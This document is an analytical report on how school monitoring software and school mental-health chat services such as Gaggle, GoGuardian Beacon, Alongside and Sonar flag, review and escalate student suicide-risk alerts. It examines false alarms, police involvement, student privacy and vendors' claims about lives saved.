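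Schools use monitoring software partly because of the staff shortages described earlier, according to *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), a commentary from the US policy institute RAND. In the usual arrangement, as described by the American Academy of Pediatrics drawing on RAND's research, the software scans school-issued devices and school-owned accounts and notifies school officials of anything it flags, and they follow up with the student. Four widely sold products, Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon, Lightspeed Alert and Securly Aware, differ in what happens between the flag and the follow-up. Two districts using the same product can differ just as much.

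### What the software reads

Gaggle scans students' school accounts on any device, including an essay typed into a school account on the family computer. In Gaggle (2021), a letter answering questions from three US senators, the company said it covered email, documents, calendar entries and chat in students' school accounts with Google, Microsoft and Canvas. At that time it didn't cover web browsing or private social media. A comparison chart from GoGuardian, a competitor, now lists web searches among the things Gaggle scans, so its coverage has probably grown.

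Beacon scans activity on school-issued devices. In June 2026, GoGuardian listed its coverage as searches, web pages (including social media), Gmail, Outlook and popular AI chat sites. GoGuardian (2025) announced the AI chat coverage for the 2025–26 school year, naming ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI. A student who confides in a chatbot on a school laptop may therefore set off an alert to a counselor, even if the chatbot's maker notifies nobody. According to a GoGuardian product sheet, Beacon also reviews the whole content of a website, so a student can trigger a flag by reading a page without typing anything.

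Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert* lists browsers, social media, YouTube, and Google and Microsoft documents as places the product monitors. The company tells parents in *10 Things Parents Need to Know About Student Safety Monitoring* that monitoring covers a personal device only when the student is logged in to a school account that the school has chosen to monitor. Securly's *Student Wellness* describes the company's Aware product as following students' "digital footprints around the clock."

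Monitoring generally continues after the school day ends. Gaggle told the senators that no customer had asked it to stop monitoring outside school hours, and that about a third of its alerts came before 8 a.m. or after 5 p.m. It sent about 360,000 alerts in the 2020–21 school year, so roughly 120,000 came when most school offices were closed.

### How a flag gets its grade

Beacon sorts suicide-related flags into five phases, which GoGuardian defines in a letter that schools can send to staff. Active Planning covers signs that a student is planning suicide, such as writing a suicide note. Suicide Ideation covers thoughts of suicide without those signs. Self Harm covers a wish to be hurt without intent to die. Help & Support covers students looking for a hotline or other help, for themselves or a friend. Suicide Research covers reading a student might do for a class assignment.

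Lightspeed rates the risk as low, medium, high or imminent. Its criteria for an imminent threat include access to a weapon, a plan, specific details and goodbye letters.

Both companies treat a plan as a sign of the most serious danger, as the Columbia scale does, but their software has to infer a plan from what the student typed. That is hard even with a long conversation, as the Sahar model's many misses showed. No comparable figures are public for Beacon or Lightspeed Alert. If they make similar mistakes, some students who have a plan will be rated at lower risk because they didn't write it down.

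An alert's grade determines whether the school gets a phone call or an email. In 2020–21, Gaggle made 8,715 emergency calls about suicide and self-harm and sent 133,998 emails, so about 6 percent of those alerts led to a call. Gaggle served about 1,500 districts, so each averaged roughly six calls and 89 emails that year.

### Whether anyone reads it before the school does

In the 2021 letter, Gaggle describes human review as a standard part of its service. One reviewer reads the flagged item and the text around it, and discards it if it looks like a false alarm. Otherwise, a second reviewer looks more closely and decides how serious and urgent it is. Gaggle hides students' names from reviewers until the most senior ones need to contact the school. The company said its reviewers were all based in the United States and had passed background checks. According to the AI Incident Database, a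 lawsuit over Gaggle's use in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that the company outsources reviews to contractors.

With Beacon, review depends on the plan a district buys. GoGuardian offers three:

| Plan | Suicide and self-harm alerts | Review by a GoGuardian specialist | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Starter | Active Planning only | None | None |
| Beacon Core | All five phases | None | None |
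| Beacon 24/7 | All five phases | Active Planning alerts only | For Active Planning alerts that a specialist has verified |

GoGuardian's *Beacon 24/7* (2020) shows that specialists were an add-on from the start, and they still are under the current contract. In its *Liminex Products Terms of Service and End User License Agreement* (2026), last updated on October 30, GoGuardian says "we do not review alerts" or act on them unless supplemental terms provide otherwise. (Liminex is GoGuardian's legal name.) The contract leaves schools responsible for acting on alerts and gives no assurance that the product will detect or prevent a suicide.

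Even in the top plan, specialists don't review alerts about a student who writes about wanting to die but doesn't appear to be planning anything. GoGuardian's *Beacon 24/7 FAQ* explains that alerts in the four phases other than Active Planning go to staff by email. Reviewers can downgrade an Active Planning alert that they think the software rated too high, but they can't upgrade an alert it rated too low, because they don't review those. The review is therefore better at sparing staff needless calls at night than at catching students whose risk the software underrated.

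Human review is optional for districts that use Lightspeed, though the company's marketing is inconsistent about this. Its guide for parents says "humans are always in the loop," but the answers at the end of the same guide say a flag goes to human reviewers "if enabled by the district." The product page tells administrators how to switch human review off in the settings, and to contact an account manager if they want to add it. In April 2026, Lightspeed Systems (2026) introduced text-message alerts for customers with an active human review license, so review was still optional. Reviewers work around the clock, but according to Lightspeed Systems' *Will human review monitor alerts outside of school hours?*, whether they watch a district's alerts after hours "depends on your settings."

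Securly sells human review of alerts as a separate service called On-Call. Genesis Technologies, a reseller, lists it as a one-year subscription with help for "a few hours each day or around-the-clock." A district could reasonably have its own counselors read alerts during the day and pay Securly to cover the nights. A district that buys only Aware could have nobody reading alerts at night.

Most vendors do not advertise human review. For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) searched a database of government purchases and an index of education products, and found 14 companies that monitor students online. Two coders read every company's website and discussed their findings until they fully agreed.

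| What the company's website reports | Companies (of 14) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring around the clock outside school | 12 | 86% |
| Flagging by AI | 10 | 71% |
| A human review team | 6 | 43% |
| Crisis response by the company's own staff | 2 | 14% |

At least four of the ten companies that flag with AI therefore reported no human reviewers. The study covers what companies advertise rather than what they do, and it probably overstates how many students have their alerts reviewed by a person. For example, GoGuardian's comparison chart lists "Human Review & Phone Call Escalation" as included for itself and four competitors, but doesn't mention that only GoGuardian's top plan has it. Parents who want to know whether anyone reads the alerts can learn more by asking the district which plan it bought and which hours that plan covers.

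### Whom the vendor calls, and in what order

The vendor's reviewer normally contacts the school, not the family. GoGuardian's specialists never call parents, and Lightspeed notifies only school officials. A member of the school's staff therefore has to respond.

GoGuardian has published the most detailed account of the calls. GoGuardian's *Configure a Beacon 24/7 Escalation List* has schools divide weekdays and weekends into shifts, assign staff to each and rank them in the order they should be called. When a specialist confirms an Active Planning alert, the steps are:

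1. The specialist calls the first person on the current shift and leaves a voicemail if they don't answer.
2. After one minute, the specialist calls that person again.
3. If there is still no answer, the specialist moves on to the next person on the list.
4. After everyone on the shift, the specialist tries the "Last Responder," whom the school has named as reachable at any hour.
5. If nobody answers, everyone on the list gets a voicemail and an email asking them to review the alert.

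Whoever answers has to confirm they are taking responsibility for the alert, then open it and record what they do. GoGuardian's *Review a Beacon 24/7 Alert* explains that the notification email names the student but leaves out what they wrote. Staff have to log in to see the text, screenshots and browsing history. This protects the student's privacy if someone else sees the email, but it can delay a counselor who has forgotten their password.

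The company says its specialists take, on average, under three and a half minutes to receive an alert, review it and start contacting the school. Securly promises to notify schools of extreme risks within five minutes. Both figures come from the vendors and cover the time until someone starts contacting the school, not the time until anyone reaches the student. GoGuardian recommends two people on every shift plus the Last Responder. If each unanswered call takes 30 seconds, a specialist would need about three minutes to try all three twice. An email can wait for hours, so calling is faster if one of the three answers.

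Much of GoGuardian's *Best Practices* is about making sure that someone answers Beacon's calls. It advises staff to give a personal number instead of an office line, save the Beacon number as a contact, and let it ring through when their phone is set to Do Not Disturb. The second call helps because some Android phones can be set to let a repeat caller through. If the schedule has a gap, Beacon sends Active Planning alerts during that period by email and text only. The settings page warns administrators about the gap but lets them save the schedule.

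On the cheaper plans, Beacon can automatically pass an alert to a second contact if the first doesn't acknowledge it within a set time. This is better than sending one email to one counselor, but the system still only notifies people.

Gaggle emails the school's emergency contacts about concerning but non-urgent items and phones them about immediate threats. Lightspeed's reviewers phone only about imminent threats and email a summary of high-risk ones.

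The designated contact isn't always a counselor. Gaggle's letter includes a story from Greeneville, Tennessee, where the school district's network administrator phoned the chief technology officer near midnight about a student with a detailed suicide plan. The district arranged mental health care for her. Two technology staff handled the alert before anyone trained in suicide risk did, which may be why GoGuardian advises against listing IT administrators as contacts unless they have mental health training.

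### When the police go to a student's home

In 2021, Gaggle's policy was to ask police dispatch for a wellness check if a child's life appeared to be in imminent danger and three attempts to reach the school's contacts had failed. Lightspeed Systems has its reviewers contact law enforcement if nobody on the call list answers. GoGuardian's published call sequence does not include contacting the police. Its specialists call only the people on the school's list, and if nobody answers, the sequence ends with voicemails and emails.

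A police wellness check can reach a student when no one else will, but officers may arrive because of one message, before anyone has spoken to the student. Without a wellness check, a verified warning about a student's suicide plan can sit unread until morning. Whether a school uses these checks matters less often if it has a good call list.

The police also need an address. In 2021, Gaggle normally had only a student's name, grade and school, and rarely held home addresses unless a district asked it to. A dispatcher would have to find the address some other way while the school office was closed. Even when school staff respond, they can have trouble finding contact details. The letter describes a Friday evening when a Gaggle alert about a Keene High School student came in while the student information system was down. The principal, his assistant principal and the police chief raced to the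 school to find a paper copy of the family's contact details. They got through to the girl's mother, who reached her just in time, according to Gaggle. A district can avoid this problem by keeping an offline copy of contact details where on-call staff can get to it.

Many districts involve the police themselves without waiting for the vendor to do so. In Missouri, districts that get alerts after hours often rely on local officers to check on students, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. Linewize, another monitoring company, suggests police as backup contacts for districts that can't cover every hour. This solves the school's staffing problem, but it makes a police visit the normal response to a weekend alert instead of a last resort.

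The school district in Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students. According to an Associated Press story published by Inquirer, its school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under the Baker Act. Officers gave these figures at public school board meetings. The Baker Act is a state law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

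That is about one hospitalization for every seven alerts, or 18 a year. The rate would probably be lower if it included every alert, because the safety program may have received only the more serious ones. A critic quoted in the same story said that many children remember involuntary examinations as "a really traumatic and damaging experience." For a student close to attempting suicide, a night in the hospital could still be well worth it. Nobody has published how many of the 72 were in that position, or how many would have agreed to go if a counselor had talked with them first. The district gave the Associated Press no comment. Amy Bennett, chief of staff at Lightspeed, whose software Polk County did not use, told the news agency that monitoring helps understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive."

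### How many alerts turn out to be nothing

Vendors rarely publish their false alarm rates, so most public information about them comes from district records. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis of data it obtained through a public records request (Fortune, 2025). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

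The positive predictive value was therefore a little over a third. That figure covers every kind of alert, including nudity, drugs and violence, so the figure for suicide alone could be higher or lower. The overall figure is still surprisingly low, because Gaggle says its reviewers remove false alarms before an alert reaches the school. Either the reviewers forwarded many harmless items, or they and the district disagreed about what counts as a concern. Both are plausible, since a reviewer who knows neither the student nor the assignment has good reason to forward anything doubtful.

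District staff do the remaining sorting. At 15 minutes per alert, the time assumed in earlier examples, 1,200 alerts take 300 hours, about 200 of them spent on nonissues. Over ten months, that is around 30 hours a month, which a district can probably manage. The alerts also burden the students involved. In Lawrence, the school called photography students to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures. The students said there was none, but News From The States reports that the files had already disappeared from their accounts, so they could not review the photos with administrators. Student journalists also objected that monitoring gave administrators access to their notes and unpublished work.

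Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, roughly 10 percent of enrollment, between October 2023 and October 2024, according to an Associated Press and *Seattle Times* investigation that appears in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, the alerts involved about one in four students. One student there had to see the principal about a short story containing a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much."

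Chele Pierce, a counselor at another Vancouver school, told the reporters that even a false alarm gives her a chance to meet a student she might not otherwise know. Brittani Phillips found a similar benefit when boys in Florida tested her app with invented reports. The benefit depends on a counselor talking with the student and on the student not seeing the conversation as a punishment. Students who are called in over fiction may avoid sensitive subjects in later stories. A student in real trouble may stop mentioning it on a school account, and the software will then miss the messages it was bought to detect.

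Each alert also creates a sensitive record that needs protection. While investigating Vancouver, the reporters accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents in response to a records request. Newsday reports that the files had no password or firewall, so anyone with the link could read them. Gaggle told the senators that it deletes data unrelated to any incident after 30 days, but it keeps incident data, which is the most private, until the student leaves the district, the district ends its contract or the district asks for a purge.

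### Students who could be outed

A message about suicide may also mention that the writer is gay or transgender. If the school passes the whole message to a parent who didn't know, it outs the student, possibly to the person they were afraid to tell. The senators asked Gaggle whether it tracked how often its product flagged LGBTQ+ students. The company replied that it couldn't, because it had no data on students' sexual orientation and its algorithm and reviewers worked on anonymous text. It cited the Trevor Project's finding that LGBTQ+ young people are four times as likely as their peers to consider, plan or attempt suicide, and said they therefore stand to gain the most from its product.

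Anonymity makes it harder for a reviewer to treat a student differently because of who they are, but it ends when the alert reaches the school with the student's name attached. Because LGBTQ+ students are at higher risk, they would get more of the help and face more of the exposure even if the software made no mistakes. If they were 10 percent of students and four times as likely as others to be suicidal, they would make up about 31 percent of the cases it found (40 out of 40 + 90).

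A counselor can greatly limit the harm by telling a parent that their child is in danger and what to do that night, without repeating the message. An automatic alert that forwards the original text doesn't allow for that judgment, which is a good reason for vendors to contact a trained member of staff before anyone contacts the family. O'Daffer and Bloss also warn that biased algorithms may flag marginalized students more often. Gaggle can't rule out this bias in its own product if it doesn't measure how often the product flags these students.

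### Whether the alerts save lives

Vendors often advertise how many lives they say they have saved. Gaggle told the senators that it believed its emergency calls in 2020–21 had saved at least 1,400 students. In the same letter, it gave the number of suicides among Americans aged 12 to 24 as just over 6,000 a year before the pandemic. It seems very unlikely that Gaggle prevented deaths equal to nearly a quarter of that national total in about 1,500 districts, among students who are mostly at the younger end of the age range. Lightspeed cites federal figures showing that more than one in five high school students have seriously considered suicide. Nearly all of them survive, so a suicidal student who triggered an alert and is alive today may well have lived without it.

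GoGuardian claims that Beacon has prevented an estimated 18,623 students from coming to physical harm since March 2020. According to a footnote in its September 2025 press release, that is the number of at-risk students Beacon notified schools about between March 2020 and July 2024. The company has therefore counted every student in an alert as saved from harm, including any who were never in danger and any whose school didn't respond. Its documentation still gave the same number in June 2026. Securly advertises more than 2,400 lives saved, a claim that also depends on what would have happened without its alerts.

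A better approach is to compare places that use the software with places that don't. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint from April 2025, compared youth suicide rates in 65 counties where schools had used Beacon for a sustained period with rates in 1,236 other counties. The data ran from 2018 to 2022. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which asks whether the gap between two groups changed after one of them adopted something new:

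Estimated effect = (change in counties with Beacon) − (change in counties without it)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national rise in suicides during the pandemic. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4 percent lower in the Beacon counties than in the other group, and the difference was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for demographics and region. They caution that the study offers only limited evidence of cause and effect.

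That caution is warranted because schools chose to buy Beacon, and a district that buys suicide-prevention software may also hire counselors or train teachers in the same year. The estimated effect of Beacon would then include the effects of those other measures. Youth suicides are also rare enough that small changes in the count matter. In a county with 50,000 young people and a rate of 10 per 100,000, the expected number is five deaths a year, and a 26.4 percent reduction would mean between one and two fewer.

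The size of the effect is another reason for doubt, because county figures include young people whose schools don't use Beacon. If Beacon covered half the young people in a typical county, and they started with the same risk as everyone else, it would have to cut suicides among them by about 53 percent to lower the county rate by 26.4 percent. That would be a larger drop than the one among the veterans who got safety plans and follow-up calls. If Beacon covered a quarter of the county's young people, even preventing every suicide among them wouldn't be enough. Beacon may well help some students, but it probably didn't produce the whole difference.

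An average over 65 counties also can't show which part of the product helped. A district deciding whether to pay for Beacon 24/7 needs to know whether phone calls save more students than emails do, which it can't learn from a comparison of counties with and without Beacon. GoGuardian (2025) acknowledges that the researchers drew no causal conclusions but says the findings "strongly suggest" a meaningful role for tools like Beacon. It doesn't name the study's funder there or in its September press release, which matters because the company uses the study to sell Beacon.

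GoGuardian also points to Neosho, a Missouri school district that averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and then reported none for four years. Luck alone would be a poor explanation if the underlying risk had stayed at two a year and the deaths were independent of each other, because the chance of four years with none would be about 1 in 3,000. But both assumptions may be wrong. Suicides among young people can cluster, and a district is most likely to buy prevention software after its worst years, when the numbers would probably have fallen anyway. GoGuardian's press release also mentions that Neosho started community programs for students' physical and emotional needs alongside Beacon, and those programs may account for much of the drop.

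## School chat services that put a person behind the chatbot

Besides monitoring accounts, schools can give students a place to write when something is wrong. Alongside and Sonar are two US services that schools buy for this purpose, and both depend on people to handle serious disclosures. With Alongside, a student talks to a chatbot, and school staff step in if the software detects danger. Students using Sonar text a trained coach from the first message, and AI suggests replies that the coach can send, change or ignore.

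Alongside is the app that alerted Brittani Phillips about the eighth grader in Florida. It serves grades 4 to 12, and TimelyCare, its owner, says more than 200 schools use it. Common Sense Media says Alongside reaches more than 100,000 students in 19 states and Sonar reaches more than 25,000 young people in nine. YPulse's *A Human AI Texting Service Is Attempting to Fill the Void* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, says Sonar launched in districts short of mental health support, mainly in low-income and rural areas. It also cites data showing that 17 percent of high schools have no counselor. Those schools have the fewest people to answer an alert, which is a good argument for a service that provides its own staff.

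### How an Alongside chat becomes an alert

Alongside's chatbot, a cartoon llama named Kiwi, helps students with everyday problems such as poor sleep and trouble with friends. Separate software scans everything they type for signs of danger. According to KQED's *Should AI Chatbots Help Students With Their Mental Health*, that software is a language model that Alongside trains on student writing, synthetic examples and keywords. Staff add new slang by hand.

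Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025), in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, set out what happened after a flag in the 2024 version:

1. Kiwi tells the student it is concerned that they are at risk of serious harm and asks whether it got that right.
2. A student who answers "yes" picks what is happening: they are thinking of hurting themselves or someone else, they are worried about someone hurting them, or another person needs help.
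3. Kiwi asks questions from a standard scale, such as the Columbia scale.
4. It directs the student to a hotline such as 988 and helps them write a safety plan.
5. While this is going on, the system emails and texts school staff.

If the student answers "no," one of Alongside's clinicians reads the chat within 24 hours to make sure it was a false alarm. This is a safeguard that some consumer apps lack, since they don't follow up after a denial. But Crisis Text Line once used the same 24-hour period to define imminent risk. A 12-year-old who doesn't want anyone to call her mother has an obvious reason to press "no," and she could be in danger well before a clinician reads her chat. Alongside could review the most alarming messages sooner without speeding up its review of every denial.

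### What the counselor gets to read

Accounts differ on how much of the conversation reaches the school. In the version that Common Sense Media tested in 2026, Kiwi told the student that the counselor would see the answers to the structured questions but not the earlier chat. Cohen and colleagues write that staff receive "the concerning message" as well as those answers. KQED reports that Alongside stores chats separately from students' names and reconnects them when a person has to see a flagged conversation, which could mean that the school gets the whole conversation.

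A counselor most likely gets the message that set off the alert and the student's answers, but not the rest of the conversation. Common Sense Media supports this by describing a staff dashboard where a counselor sees a concerning disclosure next to its risk level. Alongside may have stopped sending the original message since 2024, but none of these accounts describes the full log going to the school automatically. Students can add their own message to the alert. According to KQED, parents can request the stored chat after a crisis alert.

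Leaving the rest of the chat out of the alert protects a student who also wrote about being gay, or about a fight with a teacher who receives the alerts. The counselor may not learn that the student has been sleeping badly for three weeks, but this is a reasonable trade-off because the counselor should be asking about such things anyway.

### Who answers an Alongside alert

Alongside tells school staff that chats are confidential until a student mentions self-harm, harm to others, abuse or harassment. The school then has to act. KQED reports that Alongside requires partner schools to assign people to receive alerts at all hours, including on holidays. The product can therefore provide staffed escalation, but it can become notification-only in a district that doesn't take this requirement seriously.

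Margie Boulware, who directs special programs for the school district in Corsicana, Texas, worried about what would happen if a student struggled at 3 a.m. while she was asleep. When an alert came in over a Christmas break, she took ten minutes to see it. By then the principal had seen it and called her, the student support council had texted her, and the student had started the assessment questions. Boulware contacted the local police chief, and the student talked to a counselor that afternoon.

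The difference in speed came from the extra people on the list. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of seeing an alert within ten minutes, independently of the others. The chance that nobody sees it in that time is 70 percent with one person on the list, 34 percent with three (0.7³), and 4 percent with nine. Real lists do worse on Christmas morning, when everyone is busy at once. A long list also lets each person assume that somebody else is handling the alert. GoGuardian makes whoever answers its calls confirm that they are taking responsibility, and a school could adopt the same rule for Alongside.

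One Virginia school division sends each alert to nine people per school, including counselors, social workers, psychologists and administrators. Division staff told Fredericksburg Parent (2025) that someone had checked on the student in person within 15 minutes each time. The division opens the chat only from 7:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so alerts arrive when staff are around. But Sonar says 77 percent of its users write late at night or early in the morning, so the division may miss many of the students who would have used the chat.

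Districts also differ on whether they alert parents automatically. In Cumberland County, North Carolina, administrators planned to send alerts about suicide or self-harm to the school and, by text, to a parent or guardian, according to CityView's *How Cumberland County Administrators Plan to Use a Multicolored Llama and AI*. A parent who reads the text can reach a child at home within a minute, but the software can't detect when the parent is the reason the child is in danger.

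### How Sonar's coaches handle a crisis

At Sonar, a person makes that judgment. Under its protocol, the coach keeps texting the student while Sonar notifies school staff and calls the emergency contact, usually the parent listed in school records. If Sonar can't reach any emergency contact, it notifies local authorities. Staff can decide that calling a parent would be wrong in a particular case, or that the law requires them to report suspected abuse.

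Because Sonar turns to the authorities when it can't reach its contacts, an out-of-date phone number can bring police to a student's home. Schools that use Sonar have good reason to check their contact records every term. Sonar also encourages parents it has called to save its direct number.

All the coaches have at least an undergraduate degree in psychology, social work or a similar field and complete 40 to 60 hours of training, including shadowing, but they aren't licensed clinicians. Sonar Mental Health describes them in a slide deck as contractors who work in shifts and cover conversations around the clock, all year. A licensed clinical team monitors the conversations and steps in when a coach needs help. In an interview for Engine's *StartupsEverywhere*, Sonar says these clinicians typically also deal with families and schools.

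Sonar also works with health care providers, where the backup is different. *Sonar Wellbeing Coaching for Teens*, from Akron Children's, tells families that Sonar may coordinate with the hospital's clinicians and that parents don't monitor their child's messages.

In the Wall Street Journal article, which Point of View republished, Bonnie Mitchell, a counselor who has studied AI in mental health, said that AI "can be fooled" because it depends on what people tell it. A human coach can ask unscripted follow-up questions but still works only from text, so a student in distress who types "I'm fine" can fool the coach too.

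| | Alongside | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes to the student | A chatbot | A trained coach, with replies suggested by AI |
| Who can notice danger | Software, with clinicians checking flags that students deny | The coach, the AI and a clinical team |
| Who contacts the family | School staff, or in some districts an automatic text | Sonar's staff |
| Who has to be awake at night | Someone on the school's alert list | Sonar's coaches and clinicians |

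### Fifteen minutes to a phone call

The most detailed outside test of both services is the risk assessment that Common Sense Media published in May 2026 with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, an academic group that works on mental health innovation. Between January 15 and April 29, researchers had more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps: Alongside, Sonar and three consumer products. They posed as young people with 13 kinds of difficulty:

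- anxiety, depression, ADHD, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and post-traumatic stress disorder
- eating disorders, mania and psychosis
- self-harm and suicidal thoughts
- conduct problems, identity and relationship stress, and attachment to the chatbot itself

Some test users disclosed a problem in one message, and others revealed it gradually. Some had two problems at once, and some took back what they had said. Psychiatrists at the Brainstorm Lab then reviewed all the transcripts against clinical standards.

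Common Sense Media rated the overall risk of Sonar "minimal" and Alongside "low." It rated the consumer app Wysa "unacceptable," and the other two consumer apps disappeared from app stores before it could rate them. It found that the AI in both kinds of product missed warning signs, and it attributes the school services' better ratings to having someone in a position to catch those mistakes rather than to better AI.

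When the researchers simulated crises in the two school services, Sonar and Alongside, a person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The Sonar tests involved disordered eating and psychosis. A Sonar employee phoned the guardian while the researcher, posing as a student, was still texting with the coach, who told the researcher about the call. The Alongside tests used accounts for children aged 8, 11 and 15. Someone followed up on all three, and in the most serious case started the mandated reporting process, which the law requires when harm to a child is suspected.

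This is good evidence that both services can work, but much weaker evidence of how often they do, because there were only about five such simulations. A service that reached the guardian in time in just 55 percent of crises would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing five tests in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). For Sonar, which had only two simulations, a service that succeeded just 22 percent of the time would have the same chance of passing both. The researchers used a single test account for Sonar and three for Alongside. The assessment also doesn't give the time of day of the calls, which matters because a crisis at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is a much harder test than one at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday.

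The result is also harder to interpret for Alongside than for Sonar. Sonar's own staff handle crises, so a test of Sonar covers most of the escalation process. In a real Alongside crisis, a particular school's staff respond, and the assessment describes the responder only as "a real person". The 15-minute figure doesn't guarantee the same response time in a district with two people on its alert list. Students can't download either service on their own, so the researchers probably needed help to set up their accounts. If staff recognized a test account, they may have responded faster than usual.

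Sonar's coaches are unlicensed and work under licensed supervisors, so Common Sense Media's press release *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes the safer apps as ones that "integrate licensed human professionals." The difference matters to a district comparing prices, because a service can easily cut supervision without changing what students see.

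The institute that ran the tests gets money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates. It says companies don't influence what it tests, how it scores or what it publishes. It doesn't name its funders in the assessment, so readers can't check whether any of them make the five apps. The researchers tested how the products behave but didn't follow any real students, so the ratings don't show whether young people end up safer.

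### A suicidal disclosure marked "Risk Level: None"

In Alongside's most worrying error, its software flagged at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts but labeled it "Risk Level: None" in the counselors' dashboard. A counselor who opens every alert would still find the disclosure, but one with many unread alerts and little time would sensibly start with those marked severe. The "None" label might lead her to open this one later than if it had no label.

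Common Sense Media recommends that any alert about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders carry a suitable risk level, and that only a person should be able to lower it. That would make more work for counselors, but it favors false alarms over missed risks.

Alongside also failed to alert schools consistently to signs of an eating disorder that could need urgent medical care, although it notified them automatically about suicidal thoughts. This may be partly because the 2024 version's list of dangers covered self-harm, suicide, violence, abuse and harassment but not eating disorders, and a system with no category for a danger may not alert anyone even when a student describes it plainly.

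Two other weaknesses affect escalation less directly. A student who described a set of delusional beliefs in one session could come back to a chatbot that treated them as new. Kiwi also wrote at a seventh-grade reading level to all three test accounts, including the eight-year-old's. A third grader who misunderstood its risk questions might give answers that make a serious situation look mild.

Elsa Friis, Alongside's director of product and clinical care, said in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing* (Prothero, 2026) that the company had "already implemented the recommendations," including better escalation for eating disorders, and was still working on making the app easier for younger students to understand. Alongside told Common Sense Media that clear signs of unsafe weight loss now alert the school without waiting for Alongside's staff to review them, but Common Sense Media had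 not confirmed this with its own tests. The recommendations also included new procedures for psychosis and mania and a memory for serious disclosures that lasts across sessions. Those are large changes to make in the weeks between the end of testing and Friis's statement, so a district should ask for a demonstration.

*Why district leaders need a framework for evaluating youth AI safety*, TimelyCare's marketing response, presents Alongside as one of the lowest-risk tools in the assessment and promotes S.U.R.E., a 40-item checklist that Alongside developed for judging chatbots. The checklist has a sensible rule that any product that fails on safety fails overall. Common Sense Media itself recommends S.U.R.E. to schools as a benchmark for the level of documentation to expect. Still, a district shouldn't rely only on a test written by a company it is considering hiring.

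### When a coach approves the AI's reply too easily

Sonar's main weakness comes from having each coach help many students at once. The company told Common Sense Media that a coach has about 15 active conversations on average and may have 30 or more within an hour at busy times, typically after school and later on weekday evenings. In early 2025, YPulse reported that coaches handled 15 to 25 chats at a time.

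A coach with 30 conversations in an hour has an average of two minutes per student. If each student sends six messages, the coach gets 180 messages and has 20 seconds to read each one, check the AI's suggestion and reply. Sonar says that its conversations aren't live like phone calls, and that only some need attention at any moment. It also says that it adjusts staffing as volume and seriousness change, and that it doesn't aim to maximize the number of conversations per coach. This explanation is plausible for students chatting about homework, but once one of the 30 is in danger, the coach has to concentrate on that student and somebody else has to take over the other 29.

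The time pressure makes it tempting to approve a suggested reply after a glance, which Common Sense Media calls automation bias. Suppose one suggestion in 200 overlooks a sign of danger. A coach who sends 180 messages an hour would see about one bad suggestion an hour. Approving without much thought would almost always turn out fine, so the coach would get little practice at spotting the exceptions.

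A suggestion can also change how the coach reads the message. If a student writes "I can't do this anymore" and the AI drafts a kind reply about studying, a tired coach may assume the student is worried about exams. According to Engine, the software also bases its suggestions on summaries of past conversations. Coaches work in shifts, so a new coach may know a student mainly through such a summary and can't easily tell what it left out.

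Common Sense Media warned that Sonar's coaches might approve replies without reading them. It cited general research on how hard people find it to check AI's work, which doesn't show that Sonar's coaches do this. The coaches did well in its tests and were the only ones in the assessment who screened effectively for OCD. It recommends training coaches on the AI's common errors, rewarding them for catching mistakes, and reviewing records of what they changed. Sonar didn't reply to Prothero's request for comment before her article came out.

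Sonar could measure the problem by occasionally inserting a flawed suggestion, blocking it from reaching the student, and counting how many coaches catch it. This would be more informative than the share of suggestions that coaches edit, because a good suggestion needs no editing. Sonar could then compare the results at 15 conversations with those at 30 and use the comparison to set a limit.

### What the companies' own figures show

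Alongside says it identifies more than 1,800 students a year for immediate intervention. Spread over 200 schools, that would be about nine per school. The figure doesn't show how many of those students someone reached or how many were in real danger.

The company also says its staff have reviewed 6,000 chats that the software didn't flag. This figure is potentially more valuable because it could show how many crises the software misses. Suppose those 6,000 chats were a random sample and contained six missed crises, or one in 1,000. If students had 200,000 unflagged chats a year, the software would miss about 200 crises. If it caught 1,800 real crises in the same year, its sensitivity would be 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90 percent. A district should ask Alongside how it chose the 6,000 chats and how many crises it found in them.

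In the Virginia division, Alongside had produced 15 alerts by November 2025, and ten had led to a safety plan. That suggests most alerts there were worth a counselor's time, although a careful counselor might also make a plan with a student at fairly low risk. Students can use the app unless their families opt out, and 24 families had. A division official defended the opt-out policy as a "safety net" that catches as many problems as possible. Parents complained at school board meetings about privacy, the use of AI and confusing information, and the official conceded that the division should have handled the rollout better.

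Sonar reports that partner schools had 33 percent fewer referrals to clinicians and 25 percent fewer disciplinary incidents. The drop in referrals could mean that coaches solved problems early, or that students who needed a clinician got a coach instead. Sonar also says a third of its users have been escalated to additional support, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. No peer-reviewed study of Sonar exists yet, but the company is talking to academic partners about randomized trials.

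### The Alongside pilot study

Common Sense Media describes Alongside's peer-reviewed study as an independent evaluation, but Alongside collected the data, and some of the study's authors, including Friis, work for the company. Researchers at Northwestern University received the data without names attached.

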